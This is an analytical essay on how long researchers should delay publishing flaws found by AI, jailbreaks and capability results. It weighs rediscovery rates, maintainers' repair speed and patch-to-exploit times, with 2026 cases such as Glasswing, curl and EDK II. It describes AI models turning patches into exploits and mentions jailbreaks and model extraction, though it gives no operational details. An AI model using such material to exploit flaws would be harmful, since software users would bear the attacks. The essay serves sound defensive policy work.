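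*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) also assumes constant rates. It calculates the chance that a defender finishes installing protection before attackers get a similar model and before the public release. In the notation used here, that chance is s/(s + r) × (1 − e^(−(s + r)T)). With s at 1% a day and fast rediscovery, the chance is 14% for a 17-day delay and cannot exceed 38% however long the delay. With slow rediscovery, it can reach 96%. In one of the paper's examples, attackers work eight times as fast as defenders, and a year's head start gives a defender only an 11% chance of finishing in time.

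The best head start under Commey's main assumptions is 1.72 years, but he warns against treating this as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum he imposed. He also tried thousands of combinations of assumptions. Keeping a model under the developer's control was the best policy in 7.7% of them when he allowed a narrow range of values, and in 32.3% when he allowed a wide range.

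### Swire's account

In 2004, the legal scholar Peter Swire asked why many computer experts distrust "security through obscurity" while soldiers learn that "loose lips sink ships". According to a synopsis in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, his answer is that the effect of disclosure depends on how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. In what he calls the open-source case, disclosure helps mainly defenders, so it improves security. In the military case, it helps mainly attackers. He calls the case where it helps both "information sharing" and the case where it helps neither "public domain".

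The rule derived above makes the same comparison with numbers. It is equivalent to saying that researchers should wait while e^(−rT) is greater than 1 − s/p. The left side is the chance that publication would tell attackers something new. The right side is the fraction by which keeping the result secret would slow defenders' protection, compared with publishing it. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) pointed out that Swire ranks these effects only as high or low. Numbers make the trade-off easier to see, but invented numbers are no better evidence than his rankings.

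Ignoring either what attackers gain from publication or what defenders gain leads to bad advice. In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, Shapiro and Siegel criticise policymakers for assuming that governments should never share information that might help terrorists. This assumption considers only what attackers gain, and following it would keep almost any useful warning secret.

Swire also explains why secrecy often works worse for computers than for military bases. A hidden defense can surprise an enemy who attacks once, but attackers can easily try mass-market software many times and learn from each attempt. In the model, easy repeated attempts mean a high r. This suggests short delays for jailbreaks of public chatbots, which anyone can test repeatedly, and longer delays for results that require a laboratory or a model that only a few people can use.

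He thinks disclosure helps defenders most when there are many of them, when nobody can reach them without also informing attackers, and when no authority can make them act. Those conditions keep s low compared with p. They fit the millions of people who use open-source software better than the few companies that make synthetic DNA.

Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, thought Swire's comparison with physical security was wrong. People notice when someone steals a chair, he argued, but they may not know when someone has hacked them. If researchers could see every attack, they wouldn't need to estimate r. They could keep the result secret while defenders made progress and publish as soon as the first attack came. Disclosure policies that make an exception for active exploitation do roughly this, but when attacks leave no trace, researchers have to estimate how soon someone else will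 find the same thing.

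## How soon others find the same thing

In the worked cases above, the best delay fell from 646 days to 17 when the chance of rediscovery rose from 15% in a year to 50% in six weeks. The speed of rediscovery is the first factual question on which the four positions disagree. People who would publish early expect others to find whatever an AI model has found within weeks, while people who would wait for a defence need the finding to stay secret until then. Two studies from 2017 measured rates close to the slower one. The evidence for the faster rate is a few incidents, most of them from 2026.

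### Two studies from 2017

Both studies came out of a debate about whether the US government should keep software flaws secret for its own use or tell the vendors. If criminals and other countries soon find the same flaws, keeping them secret leaves Americans exposed to attack.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 report for the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart studied 207 programs that exploited zero-day flaws, meaning flaws with no public fix. A private group had collected the programs between 2002 and 2016. Outsiders publicly disclosed about 40% of the flaws over those 14 years. If the group had checked its collection once a year and removed the programs whose flaws had become public, it would have removed 5.76% in the median year. With a check every 90 days, the median would have been 0.87% per check.

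These figures understate the risk for someone who has just found a flaw. The collection included attacks whose status the researchers couldn't establish, and a median gives little weight to years in which many flaws came out. In a separate analysis of 127 attacks with known discovery dates, Ablon and Bogart estimated that a flaw stayed out of public view for 6.9 years on average. They assumed a constant rate of discovery, which implies that a flaw has about a 13.5% chance of becoming public in its first year (1 − e^(−1/6.9)) and a 3.5% chance in its first 90 days. The first-year risk is more than twice the familiar 6% yearly figure, which comes from the same data.

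In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) counted how often two different parties reported the same flaw to a vendor before the fix became public. They used records of serious flaws in two browsers, a phone operating system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Schneier also defends full disclosure.

| Software | Period | Flaws | Flaws with a second finder | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
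| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

People still quote a higher figure, 15% to 20% a year, from the abstract of the paper's first version, which appears in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*. The researchers revised it three months later because some of Chrome's supposed duplicates came from Google's automated testing system logging the same bug twice, and others came from one person sending in several reports.

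Even the revised figures aren't quite annual rates, although the paper treats them as such. People have little reason to report a flaw again once a patch is public, so the count effectively stops then. For both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the second reports came within about a month of the first. Rediscovery may be fastest at the start, but the same pattern would appear if vendors patched most flaws quickly and later finders didn't report them.

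### Why the studies disagree

Much of the gap between 6% and 12.7% disappears once RAND's figure is restated for a new flaw, but the two studies still measured different things. RAND's private group collected flaws for secret use and had good reason to prefer ones that would last. About 60% of its attacks were on closed-source software, while Herr and colleagues studied open-source projects that many people search for flaws to earn rewards. RAND's data counted a second finder only after that person went public, whereas the other study also counted people who reported the flaw privately to the vendor.

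In 2017, Ablon and Bogart suggested that their figure was also low because secret collectors and public bug hunters use different techniques and so find different flaws. They remarked in passing that even deeply buried flaws could have many finders if everyone searched in the same way. This describes what happens when thousands of people use the same few AI models to search the same code.

The formula needs the rate at which attackers find the same flaw, but both studies offer only a substitute because neither could count attackers who found a flaw and told nobody. Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, raised this objection to RAND's figures in The Intercept (2017). He argued that critics of secret collections of flaws worry about overlap with other secret collections, which public disclosures don't reveal. The rate for attackers could also be lower than the measured one, since most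 of the second finders in the vendors' records were honest people looking for a reward or doing their jobs.

The older data also bear on whether severity should affect a deadline. Silvanovich, writing for Project Zero, argued that a flaw's severity doesn't change how likely attackers are to find it. Figures that Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes, gave Herr and colleagues suggest otherwise. It had received duplicate reports for 16.9% of its most severe flaws, but for 28.1% and 25.8% of those in the next two classes. Perhaps the worst flaws were harder to find. That difference may no longer hold when a model searches a whole program and reports everything it finds.

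### Duplicate finds in 2026

In April 2026 Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, reported a flaw that let anyone buy from an online store without paying. The store replied that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Ten other finders in six weeks is about one every four days. At that rate, and if protection is four times as fast in public as in secret, the formula gives a best delay of about one day.

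One story is far too little evidence for that. Anand wrote about this report because it was striking, and The Decoder doesn't mention how many of his other reports had no duplicates. The count comes from an unnamed company, and nobody else has checked the figure. A way to get goods for free is also one of the first things anyone would look for in an online store. In the 2017 records, which predate AI bug-hunting of this kind, one flaw already had 11 duplicate reports, so an extreme case can occur even when the typical case hasn't changed.

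Anand also quotes someone whose job is to sort incoming reports and who sees waves of nearly identical ones within days of an AI-assisted find. This is more useful than the single case because it describes a pattern across many flaws, but it is still one person's impression rather than a count.

The second incident involves Dirty Frag, a pair of flaws in the Linux kernel that together give an ordinary user full control of a machine. Hyunwoo Kim, who found them, agreed a five-day embargo with the organisations that distribute Linux. Within hours, someone else published details of one of the flaws. Kim then released his own account, before any distributor had a patch ready. Microsoft saw attacks within a day.

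According to The Decoder, the outsiders independently discovered the same class of flaw, which is a weaker claim than discovering the same flaw. Kim had also submitted his patches publicly, so an outsider could have worked backwards from them. About a week before the embargo, another team had published a similar Linux flaw, Copy Fail, which showed others what kind of mistake to look for. Dirty Frag is good evidence that a short embargo can fail almost at once, but we can't infer much from it about how often two people find the same thing unaided.

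Herr and colleagues noticed that researchers' published work can lead others to the same flaws. In 2017, anyone who followed the published work of Tavis Ormandy and Natalie Silvanovich could guess that Microsoft's malware scanner was worth searching. Finders who take such a hint aren't fully independent, but anyone planning an embargo should still count them, because attackers can take the same hint.

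The clearest case of independent discovery is a flaw in EDK II, open-source code that manufacturers use as the basis for the software that starts most servers. IlSoftware.it's *Secure Boot, Google e Anthropic scoprono una falla UEFI* dates the flaw to April 2008. It reports that Google found it with its Gemini models and Anthropic found it separately with an unreleased research model. MadRobot's *Unreleased Anthropic AI finds 18-year-old server firmware flaw* (2026) reports that the two discoveries happened at about the same time.

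These reports give no exact discovery dates, so we can't use them to calculate a rate of rediscovery. The two companies that found the flaw were also unusual, because both have some of the world's strongest models and staff who specialise in such work. TechRadar's *Most data centers and servers on the planet could be vulnerable* reported no known attacks that used the flaw, so there is no sign that a criminal group had also found it.

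The case does show that a flaw's age is a poor guide to how soon someone will find it. This one went unnoticed for 18 years, and then two parties found it at almost the same time. Similarly, in 2014 two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for a little over two years. A new tool can give many people at once the ability to find an old flaw. In the simple model above, rediscovery is equally likely every day, but the chance probably jumps whenever a stronger AI model becomes available. Someone who finds a flaw with a new public model should expect others to find it soon, even if experts had missed it for years.

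The EDK II embargo ended early because of a company's slip, not because someone else rediscovered the flaw. The researchers had planned to publish in January 2027, but AMI, a firmware company, posted a proposed fix on a public site in September 2026, according to Clubic's *Une faille critique vieille de 16 ans menace des serveurs*. The project adopted the fix on October 15 and published a warning a week later. Estimates of how long a secret will last should include the chance of such slips as well as the chance of rediscovery, and firmware involves many companies that could make one.

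Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported that Garrity of VulnCheck counted 1,654 duplicates among the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's ledger, or 22.5%, which is close to the old figure for Android. But the article doesn't explain whose finds the duplicates repeat. Duplicates also arise when a model searches the same software twice or when two teams work in the same programme. When Herr and colleagues removed repeats of this kind from their data, their rates for Chrome and Firefox fell by about three percentage points. The article's numbers also conflict, since it reports 1,668 duplicates added to the ledger after September but only 1,654 in total.

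No one appears to have measured the rediscovery rate for 2026. It has probably risen since 2017, because more people are searching with similar tools. Project Zero and Anthropic, which both handle many reports, believed this strongly enough to shorten their deadlines in November. Their experience deserves some weight, but they published no figure, and the incidents above are consistent with either a doubling of the old rate or a fiftyfold increase.

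### Capability results and jailbreaks

Outsiders need access to a closed model, or to another with the same ability, to rediscover a measurement of what it can do, because they can't get that result by reading code.

Suppose that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months overall, and that leading Chinese models trail by four to seven months on hacking tasks. If a developer finds a dangerous ability in a closed model on the day it finishes training, anyone could download a model with a similar ability four to seven months later. A 12-month embargo starting on the day of the finding would continue for five to eight months after that. If the developer first spends two months on testing and briefing, only two to five months remain between the start of the embargo and the release of a similar model.

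These lags are assumptions, and an average lag can be wrong for a particular ability. An open-weight model might match a closed one on a broad set of tests and still fail at the task that made the finding dangerous. It might also master that task early if its developer trained it for security work. Estimating the lag requires tests of the ability in question, with comparable tools and running costs.

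Rival companies may catch up much sooner. OpenAI was preparing a model similar to Claude Mythos Preview the same month Anthropic announced it, and Google's models found the EDK II flaw at about the same time as Anthropic's. Withholding a capability result from other leading developers can therefore achieve almost nothing, even when ordinary criminals are still months away from using it. If the closed model is already on sale, criminals can also find out what it does by trying it, unless its safeguards stop them.

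The lag between closed and downloadable models also matters for software flaws. Once a downloadable model can find the flaws that a closed model found, attackers can search for them on their own computers, unseen by any company. Keeping the flaws secret then gives much less protection if maintainers haven't fixed them. For a large batch of findings, the release of that model is a more natural limit on the delay than a separate deadline for each flaw.

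There is hardly any data on how soon others find the same jailbreak. Several people found Nasr and colleagues' ChatGPT trick within weeks of them, but that is only one case, and anyone with an account could try the trick.

### More holders make a weaker embargo

Each new finder is also another person who can end the embargo. Suppose eleven people have made the same finding independently, as in Anand's case, and each has a 5% chance of publishing before the agreed date. The chance that all eleven stay silent is 0.95^11, or 57%, so the chance that at least one publishes early is 43%. With two finders it would be about 10%, and with fifty it would be 92%. To keep the risk below 10% with eleven finders, each would have to be less than 1% likely to publish early.

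Nobody in this example has to be careless or malicious. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a situation in which several well-meaning people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each judges its value with some error. If anyone who thinks the step is good goes ahead, the most optimistic person effectively decides for the group, and the group acts more often than it should. The paper advises people in this position to hold back more than their own judgement suggests, for instance by talking to the others first or deferring to the group's view.

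Finders of the same flaw can rarely follow this advice, because they don't know about each other. The vendor receives all their reports. If it told each finder how many others there were, as the store told Anand, they could agree on a date. Vendors that want more time have a reason not to share the number, because a high count is a strong argument for publishing sooner.

The unilateralist's curse is a reason for holders of a result to coordinate, but not necessarily to wait long. Anand asks how many other people have found a flaw and stayed quiet if ten honest researchers have reported it. Nobody knows, but each new report makes it less likely that the number is zero. Once there are eleven reports, even perfect secrecy among the people who sent them may keep only users from learning about the flaw.

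If publication requires everyone's consent, one overly cautious person can block it, a problem Diggans saw among reviewers of sensitive biology papers. A vote, or a date agreed at the start, gives less power to whoever is most mistaken, whether they are too cautious or not cautious enough.

### Measuring the rate

Vendors and reward programmes already hold most of the records needed. For each flaw, they could publish the date of every report, whether the finders belonged to separate organisations, which AI models they used, and when the patch came out. The patch date is needed because reports stop after it. Ablon and Bogart faced a similar problem with attacks that were still secret when their study ended, and the statistical methods they borrowed from medical research on survival would work here too. Anthropic could start by marking which duplicates in its ledger came from outside its own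 programme.

Researchers wouldn't need a large sample to tell the two worked cases apart. If they followed 100 unpatched flaws for 90 days, they should expect someone else to find about 4 of them at the slow rate and about 77 at the fast rate.

These records would still leave out attackers. Companies could estimate how often attackers find the same flaws by checking how many of the flaws they were keeping secret were used in attacks before disclosure. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings by early November 2026, which is enough to detect even a rare event. The estimate would be a minimum because some attacks leave no trace.

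Testers can test the open-weight lag directly. Every few months, they could give the newest open-weight model the code in which a closed model had found flaws, without saying where the flaws were, and count how many it found. Flaws that are still secret suit this test best, because the open-weight model's training data can't have included them. Testers could run the model on their own computers, so they wouldn't have to show the flaws to anyone new.

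## Whether defenders use the time they are given

If a maintainer leaves a private report unread for 90 days, users are no safer at the end, and attackers have had that time to find the flaw themselves. A delay helps only to the extent that defenders use it to protect users, and people who set embargoes disagree about how much protection defenders add.

Repairing a software flaw takes four stages. The maintainer confirms the report, writes a fix and releases it, and then users install it. The security consultancy SRLabs (2026) uses a similar list of stages to argue that finding flaws achieves little until the fixes reach the software people run.

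### Two counts of the same repairs

Anthropic's dashboard covers the first two stages for thousands of flaws. On November 2, 2026, it listed 37,966 candidates, which are crashes and suspected flaws that Claude produced and that may not be real flaws. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, who had acknowledged 3,635 and, as far as Anthropic knew, patched 629.

Some of the delay comes before anyone reports the flaw to the maintainer who could fix it. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 of the reports to maintainers had gone through this review. Anthropic says many confirmed bugs remain unreported because it lacks the capacity to report them. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

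The table shows how the counts changed after Anthropic opened its public ledger in May. The May dashboard figures come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). A dash means the figure is unknown.

| | May 22 | About September 1 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | – | 3,635 |
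| Patched, on the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Fixed, in the ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the ledger's 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates, which gives a repair rate of about 0.6%. This is unfair to maintainers, who can't fix flaws they haven't been told about. Of the flaws they had been told about, maintainers had fixed 4% according to the ledger and 12% according to the dashboard.

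The ledger probably shows fewer fixes than the dashboard because it adds them later. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the ledger names a finding only when its disclosure window closes, and in June Garrity noted that the company's policy included a 45-day wait after a patch. A flaw patched in October could therefore be in the dashboard's total but not yet in the ledger's. The wait can't explain the whole gap, however. The dashboard showed 421 patches around September 1, and a 45-day wait for all of them would have ended by mid-October, but the ledger showed only 217 in November. Anthropic may have extended many of the waits or not kept the ledger up to date.

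Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that neither count includes repairs that Glasswing partners quietly make in their own products. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) thought there was "something fishy" about the small number of patches and complained that Anthropic wouldn't release the details needed to understand it.

A low share can also mean that many reports are recent. More than half of the 5,087 reports entered the ledger after about September 1, so many maintainers had probably had them for only a few weeks. The older reports are a better guide. Maintainers had received 1,596 by May 22, and even if all 629 patches were for those reports, about 60% of them had no known patch 164 days later. The true share could be somewhat lower, because Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals and may not know about every fix. Still, it seems that most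 of those maintainers could have had the full 90 days and another 74 without producing a patch.

### Confirming the report

By May, maintainers had acknowledged 91% of Anthropic's reports, but by November the share had fallen to 71%. In between, Anthropic began sending large numbers of reports that no outside firm had checked, some to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 of these unchecked reports by October 8. The November dashboard lists only 3,225, after Anthropic found that many repeated its earlier findings and withdrew some others. Maintainers may have spent time on the duplicate and withdrawn reports too.

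The developers of curl, a data transfer tool that runs on more than 30 billion devices, asked Anthropic to scan its code, and on November 5 they received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, project lead Daniel Stenberg writes that five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Of the rest, 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs at all. The remaining report was completely wrong, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

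Of the reports, 91% described a real problem, but only 11% described a vulnerability. This helps explain why maintainers complain about the reports they get even though Anthropic publishes a "true positive rate" of 94.2%. The outside firms behind that rate count bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Some of the unpatched reports in Anthropic's totals may therefore not matter much. Stenberg considered the reports high in quality but thought they labeled bugs as vulnerabilities far too often. The share of vulnerabilities might be higher in other projects, because curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, and researchers had already found most of its easy bugs.

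Claude's severity ratings don't help maintainers much in deciding what to read first. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of findings critical or high, while maintainers who rated the same findings put only 51.3% in those classes.

The curl team reached a first verdict on all 45 reports within 17 days and had fixed all but eleven of the problems. But this was only one batch, and the team was already exhausted. It had accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, a break that Stenberg called the "curl summer of bliss". Since October 26 it has handled low- and medium-severity flaws in public from the moment somebody reports them, and has kept only high and critical ones private.

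Stenberg attributes the change entirely to the "avalanche" of reports. He accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit minor flaws, and hopes that outsiders will help check reports and fixes. Over 90% of the reports curl received in recent years fell below high severity, so nearly everything people report to curl now has no embargo. The defenders themselves made this choice because they decided that keeping the reports private wasn't worth the burden.

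### Writing and releasing the fix

The same team acted quickly when a flaw was serious. On September 15, a researcher at Anthropic reported that a malicious server could, under rare conditions, run its own code on a curl user's machine. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and cut its release cycle from eight weeks to six. Stenberg (2026) announced that the new version would come out on October 14 and fix this flaw and 21 less serious ones.

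Confirming the flaw took less than a day, and the fix, the testing and the release schedule took up the remaining four weeks. On the normal schedule, the release would have come on about day 43 instead of day 29. A 30-day deadline would then have expired before the release, even though the team had understood the danger from the first day. Anthropic's limit at the time was 90 days, so the team hurried because the flaw was severe, not because of the deadline.

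Some of the patches suggested in the November batch were almost exactly right, but more often somebody at curl had to analyse a very long report and write the fix.

Mozilla shows how much a well-staffed project can fix. It fixed most of the issues from Anthropic's 112 reports in Firefox 148, then patched 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in Firefox 150, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. The Firefox team told Anthropic that small test cases, detailed demonstrations and suggested patches had made the reports easier to trust. Mozilla also explained which kinds of finding were worth reporting, so Anthropic could leave out the rest.

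Companies can be fast with their own code too. HotHardware reports that customers patched 2,100 flaws in the first three weeks of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans a customer's code and proposes repairs. Those customers had chosen to look for flaws and presumably had people ready to fix them, which is often not true of a volunteer who gets 45 reports in one morning.

### Installing it

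Anthropic's counts stop before the last stage, and it isn't quite clear where. The dashboard's main page describes patched flaws as those with a released fix, but the glossary requires only that a patch has "landed". In open-source work, that can mean the maintainer has changed the public code but not yet released a version with the change.

The patch gap begins when a fix is released and lasts until it reaches users. The maintainers of wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices, patched a flaw found by Mythos that would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake of a bank's website. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reported in May that the technical details were still private. That secrecy made sense because device makers had to build the new version into their products and get it to customers.

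Attackers expect some users never to install a fix. GPUStack, a program that manages the processors used for AI, had a simple way around its login check, which its developers fixed at the end of June 2026. The flaw became public a month later. In November, more than four months after the fix, DShield's *Scans for LiteLLM/Starlette (CVE-2026-42271, CVE-2026-48710)* reported attempts to exploit it. Somebody thought vulnerable copies were still worth looking for, though the attempts don't show how many there were.

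### How quickly attackers move

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, measures time-to-exploit relative to the release of a patch. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports an estimated mean of −7 days for 2025, so exploitation began on average a week before there was a patch. Google's figure for 2018 was 63 days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

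A negative mean can't measure whether attackers now study patches faster, because more attacks on unpatched flaws will lower it even if everyone who works from patches is as slow as before. If attackers exploit one flaw 30 days before its patch and another 16 days after, for example, the mean is −7. The mean also leaves out flaws that nobody exploited. And Kutscher doesn't consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, so the figure is weak evidence about what the models of 2026 have changed.

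The security company Rapid7 (2026) measures a different interval, from when a flaw becomes public to when CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, adds it to its list of flaws under attack. In 2025, the median fell from 8.5 days to 5, and the mean from 61 to 28.5. CISA may list a flaw some time after the first attack, so the time from publication to first attack was probably shorter.

Most flaws are never exploited. According to Rapid7, the share of disclosed flaws with confirmed exploitation was 0.8% in 2025, up from less than 0.1% in 2022. Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the number of disclosed flaws rose sharply in the first half of 2026, but the number of exploited flaws did not grow compared with a year earlier. VulnCheck knew of attacks on two of the 442 published flaws that it credits to Anthropic. SecurityWeek reported no public record of a real attack that successfully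 exploited a flaw in curl.

These figures weaken the claim that every week of delay is an emergency. Slow repair is still unsafe, because maintainers can't tell in advance which few flaws attackers will use, and protection against those flaws often comes too late.

### When the fix gives the flaw away

Attackers can often learn about a flaw from its fix, even if they can't read the report. Anyone can compare an open-source program's code before and after a change, sometimes weeks before the fixed version is released. With closed software, attackers compare the old and new versions of the program.

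Himanshu Anand, an analyst, says he went from a published patch to a working exploit in 30 minutes, with AI doing most of the work. The patch was for React, a popular library for building websites. His exploit could only make a program stop working, and he tried it only against a test program on his own machine. He also had an explanation of the flaw that React's developers had published. Thirty minutes is believable for an expert with an easy flaw and a good description, but it isn't typical.

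Harder targets have become cheaper to exploit, though. In tests published in March 2026, Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to get Claude Opus 4.6 to exploit the Firefox flaws it had found. It succeeded in only two cases, and the testers had first removed some of the browser's defences. By June, Mythos Preview was turning recently disclosed Firefox and Windows flaws into working exploits within hours, at about $2,000 each, according to Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*. The tests differed, so the costs aren't directly comparable, but a criminal group could afford either.

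Project Zero now plans as if there were no time between a patch and an exploit. On that assumption, secrecy stops protecting users once the fix is visible, even if the finder withholds the details for another month. If a maintainer needs 20 days to confirm, write and release a fix, and users need 40 more to install it, a 60-day embargo protects users no better than a 20-day one against an attacker who works out exploits from patches.

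In 2025, at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint Server before Microsoft patched it, and three more began after the patch, Help Net Security reported. No embargo could have stopped the first two. The other three relied on customers who hadn't yet installed the patch, and faster installation would have done more to stop them than withholding details of the flaw.

A fix can also point to flaws that nobody has repaired yet. Stenberg describes "an army of AI-using researchers" who run their models over every fix curl announces, looking for similar mistakes or gaps in the repair, and attackers can do the same.

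### Defences for AI models

A hosted model has no patch gap, and the company that runs it can withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. The company still needs time to confirm the attack and to find a change that blocks it and its variations without making the model refuse ordinary requests.

The few cases with known dates suggest that companies don't always hurry. In the 2024 model-extraction case, Google and OpenAI took about three months to limit the queries that made the attack cheap. More recently, SecurityWeek reported that problems researchers at Zenity, a security company, had disclosed to Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2025 and early 2026 were still unpatched. These may be flaws in the software around the models rather than ways past the models' safeguards, so they are weak evidence of how fast companies respond to a jailbreak.

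Better evidence would be easy to collect. A researcher who reports a jailbreak to a company could retry it every day, along with some variations, and publish the date it stopped working. This wouldn't require the company's cooperation, whereas outsiders can rarely see who has installed a software patch.

With an open-weight model, more time lets the developer release a safer version, but an attacker has good reason to keep the old one.

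Defences against biological misuse can take much longer than 90 days. In the protein-design case, the researchers worked confidentially with DNA manufacturers and others for 10 months to strengthen the screening. A new vaccine or drug may take years to develop, and people then have to receive it. A 90-day delay would end before that work had properly started. Anyone who wants to delay publication until such a defence is ready should therefore state that they are asking for years of secrecy.

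### More time or a shorter deadline

Slow repair could mean that defenders are working as fast as they can and need more time, or that they are slow because nothing forces them to hurry.

curl's experience supports the first. Its developers dealt with a dangerous flaw promptly and fell behind on trivial ones because there were so many. Some other maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down, HotHardware reported. But a longer embargo is a poor remedy for too many reports. Imagine a project that receives 20 reports a week and can handle 15, in the order they arrive. After n weeks, 5n reports are waiting, so a new one waits n/3 weeks. The project starts missing a 30-day deadline after about 13 weeks and a 90-day deadline after about 39. The longer deadline postpones the trouble by half a year, while the queue keeps growing.

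A shorter deadline wouldn't let that project handle a sixteenth report each week either. Fewer, better reports and more people to handle them would help. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic has partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers sort through the reports they receive. Maintainers had not acknowledged 1,452 of Anthropic's reports as of November 2, and the dashboard doesn't show which of them were overwhelmed and which weren't interested.

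Telling these explanations apart would require the dates of all four stages for each flaw, the number of reports the project already had waiting, and whether it had paid staff. A deadline might help if most of the time passes before anyone opens the report, but developers probably need longer if most of it passes while they test a difficult repair.

Anthropic's change of policy will help test whether shorter deadlines make maintainers patch faster. Reports it sends in December 2026 will have a 90-day limit, while similar ones sent in January 2027 will have 30 or 45 days. If maintainers patch the January reports sooner and the December ones no later than usual, the shorter deadline will have sped up their work overall. If patches for the December reports slow down by as much as those for the January reports speed up, maintainers will only have changed the order of their work. If patching times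 don't change for either group, something other than the deadline was probably limiting how fast maintainers worked.

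## How much publication adds for an attacker

Publication does no harm if every attacker already knows the result, and very little if none can use it. In the simple model above, attackers use a result as soon as they can read it. The third factual disagreement among the four positions is about how far this assumption is true.

### A framework from 2020

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe first ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing it from one another. They then ask whether attackers could apply it. A publication that includes a working tool may be all an attacker needs, while one that offers only an idea may require a lot of money and further expertise to use. They also ask whether defenders already had the knowledge, how many more people would start working on a defence, whether a good defence exists and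 how hard it is to spread.

They reject a common excuse for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing. If every researcher reasoned like this, nobody would hold anything back, so they want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. This is good advice for someone writing a norm, but worse for a finder who knows that another team will publish the result next week, because attackers will have it then whatever the finder does.

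Their main argument is that AI researchers borrowed ideas about disclosure from software security without checking whether those ideas fit AI. OpenAI called the staged release of GPT-2 "an experiment in responsible disclosure". One of the two Brown University students who replicated the model objected that software flaws often stay private for only about a month.

Shevlane and Dafoe reply that in software, a patch often takes only weeks to write, removes the flaw completely and spreads easily, and attackers may well find the flaw themselves. Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. AI misuse often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice, which are even harder to replace. Criminals have used a faked voice to impersonate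 a chief executive on the telephone. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

They were writing mostly about systems that generate convincing text or speech. For the five kinds of result considered here, the argument works unevenly.

The software norms still suit a flaw that a model finds in someone else's software, provided the maintainers can keep up with the reports they receive. They also suit a way around a hosted model's safeguards, but an open-weight model is more like the master-key locks.

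The argument that publication helps attackers is weakest for capability scores. It is a strong reason not to release a voice-cloning tool, but a measurement of how well such a tool works gives criminals very little to use. If the defence requires banks to change how they verify callers, it will take a long time, which is a reason to warn them early. The norms for disclosing software vulnerabilities do not apply to test questions, because publishing the questions does not start a repair.

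The case for delaying publication is strongest for safety methods that attackers can use. "Defending Against Neural Fake News" presents Grover, a model that can both write and detect fake news. The paper found that articles that had slipped past the detector once were harder to catch afterwards, unless the detector trained on many of them. Anyone with a copy of the detector can filter articles this way, which is a reason not to give it to everybody.

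### Attacks before and after disclosure

In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) used Symantec antivirus records of files downloaded on 11 million Windows computers between 2008 and 2012. They took malicious files known to exploit particular flaws and checked whether any had been downloaded before those flaws became public. They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before publication, including 11 not previously known to have been exploited that early. These early attacks lasted 312 days on average, and for 15 of the flaws they reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers.

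After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000, depending on the flaw. Attackers also paid attention to flaws they had not used before. Of the flaws that attackers eventually exploited, 42% came under attack within 30 days of disclosure.

The first figure doesn't isolate the effect of publication, because Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of malicious files before disclosure and detections by antivirus software after it. They could also spot an early attack only if the identical file turned up again later, so they missed attackers who altered each copy. These differences could easily explain a doubling, but almost certainly not a 100,000-fold rise.

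Even a real rise in attacks may not come from the announcement. For the four flaws with a recorded date, public attack code came out within a day of disclosure, so attackers may have been responding to a ready-made tool. A spreading attack can also lead to disclosure, when somebody notices it and the flaw becomes public. Some attackers hurry when they expect disclosure. In 2011, the attackers who broke into the security company RSA sent their malicious file to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw became public.

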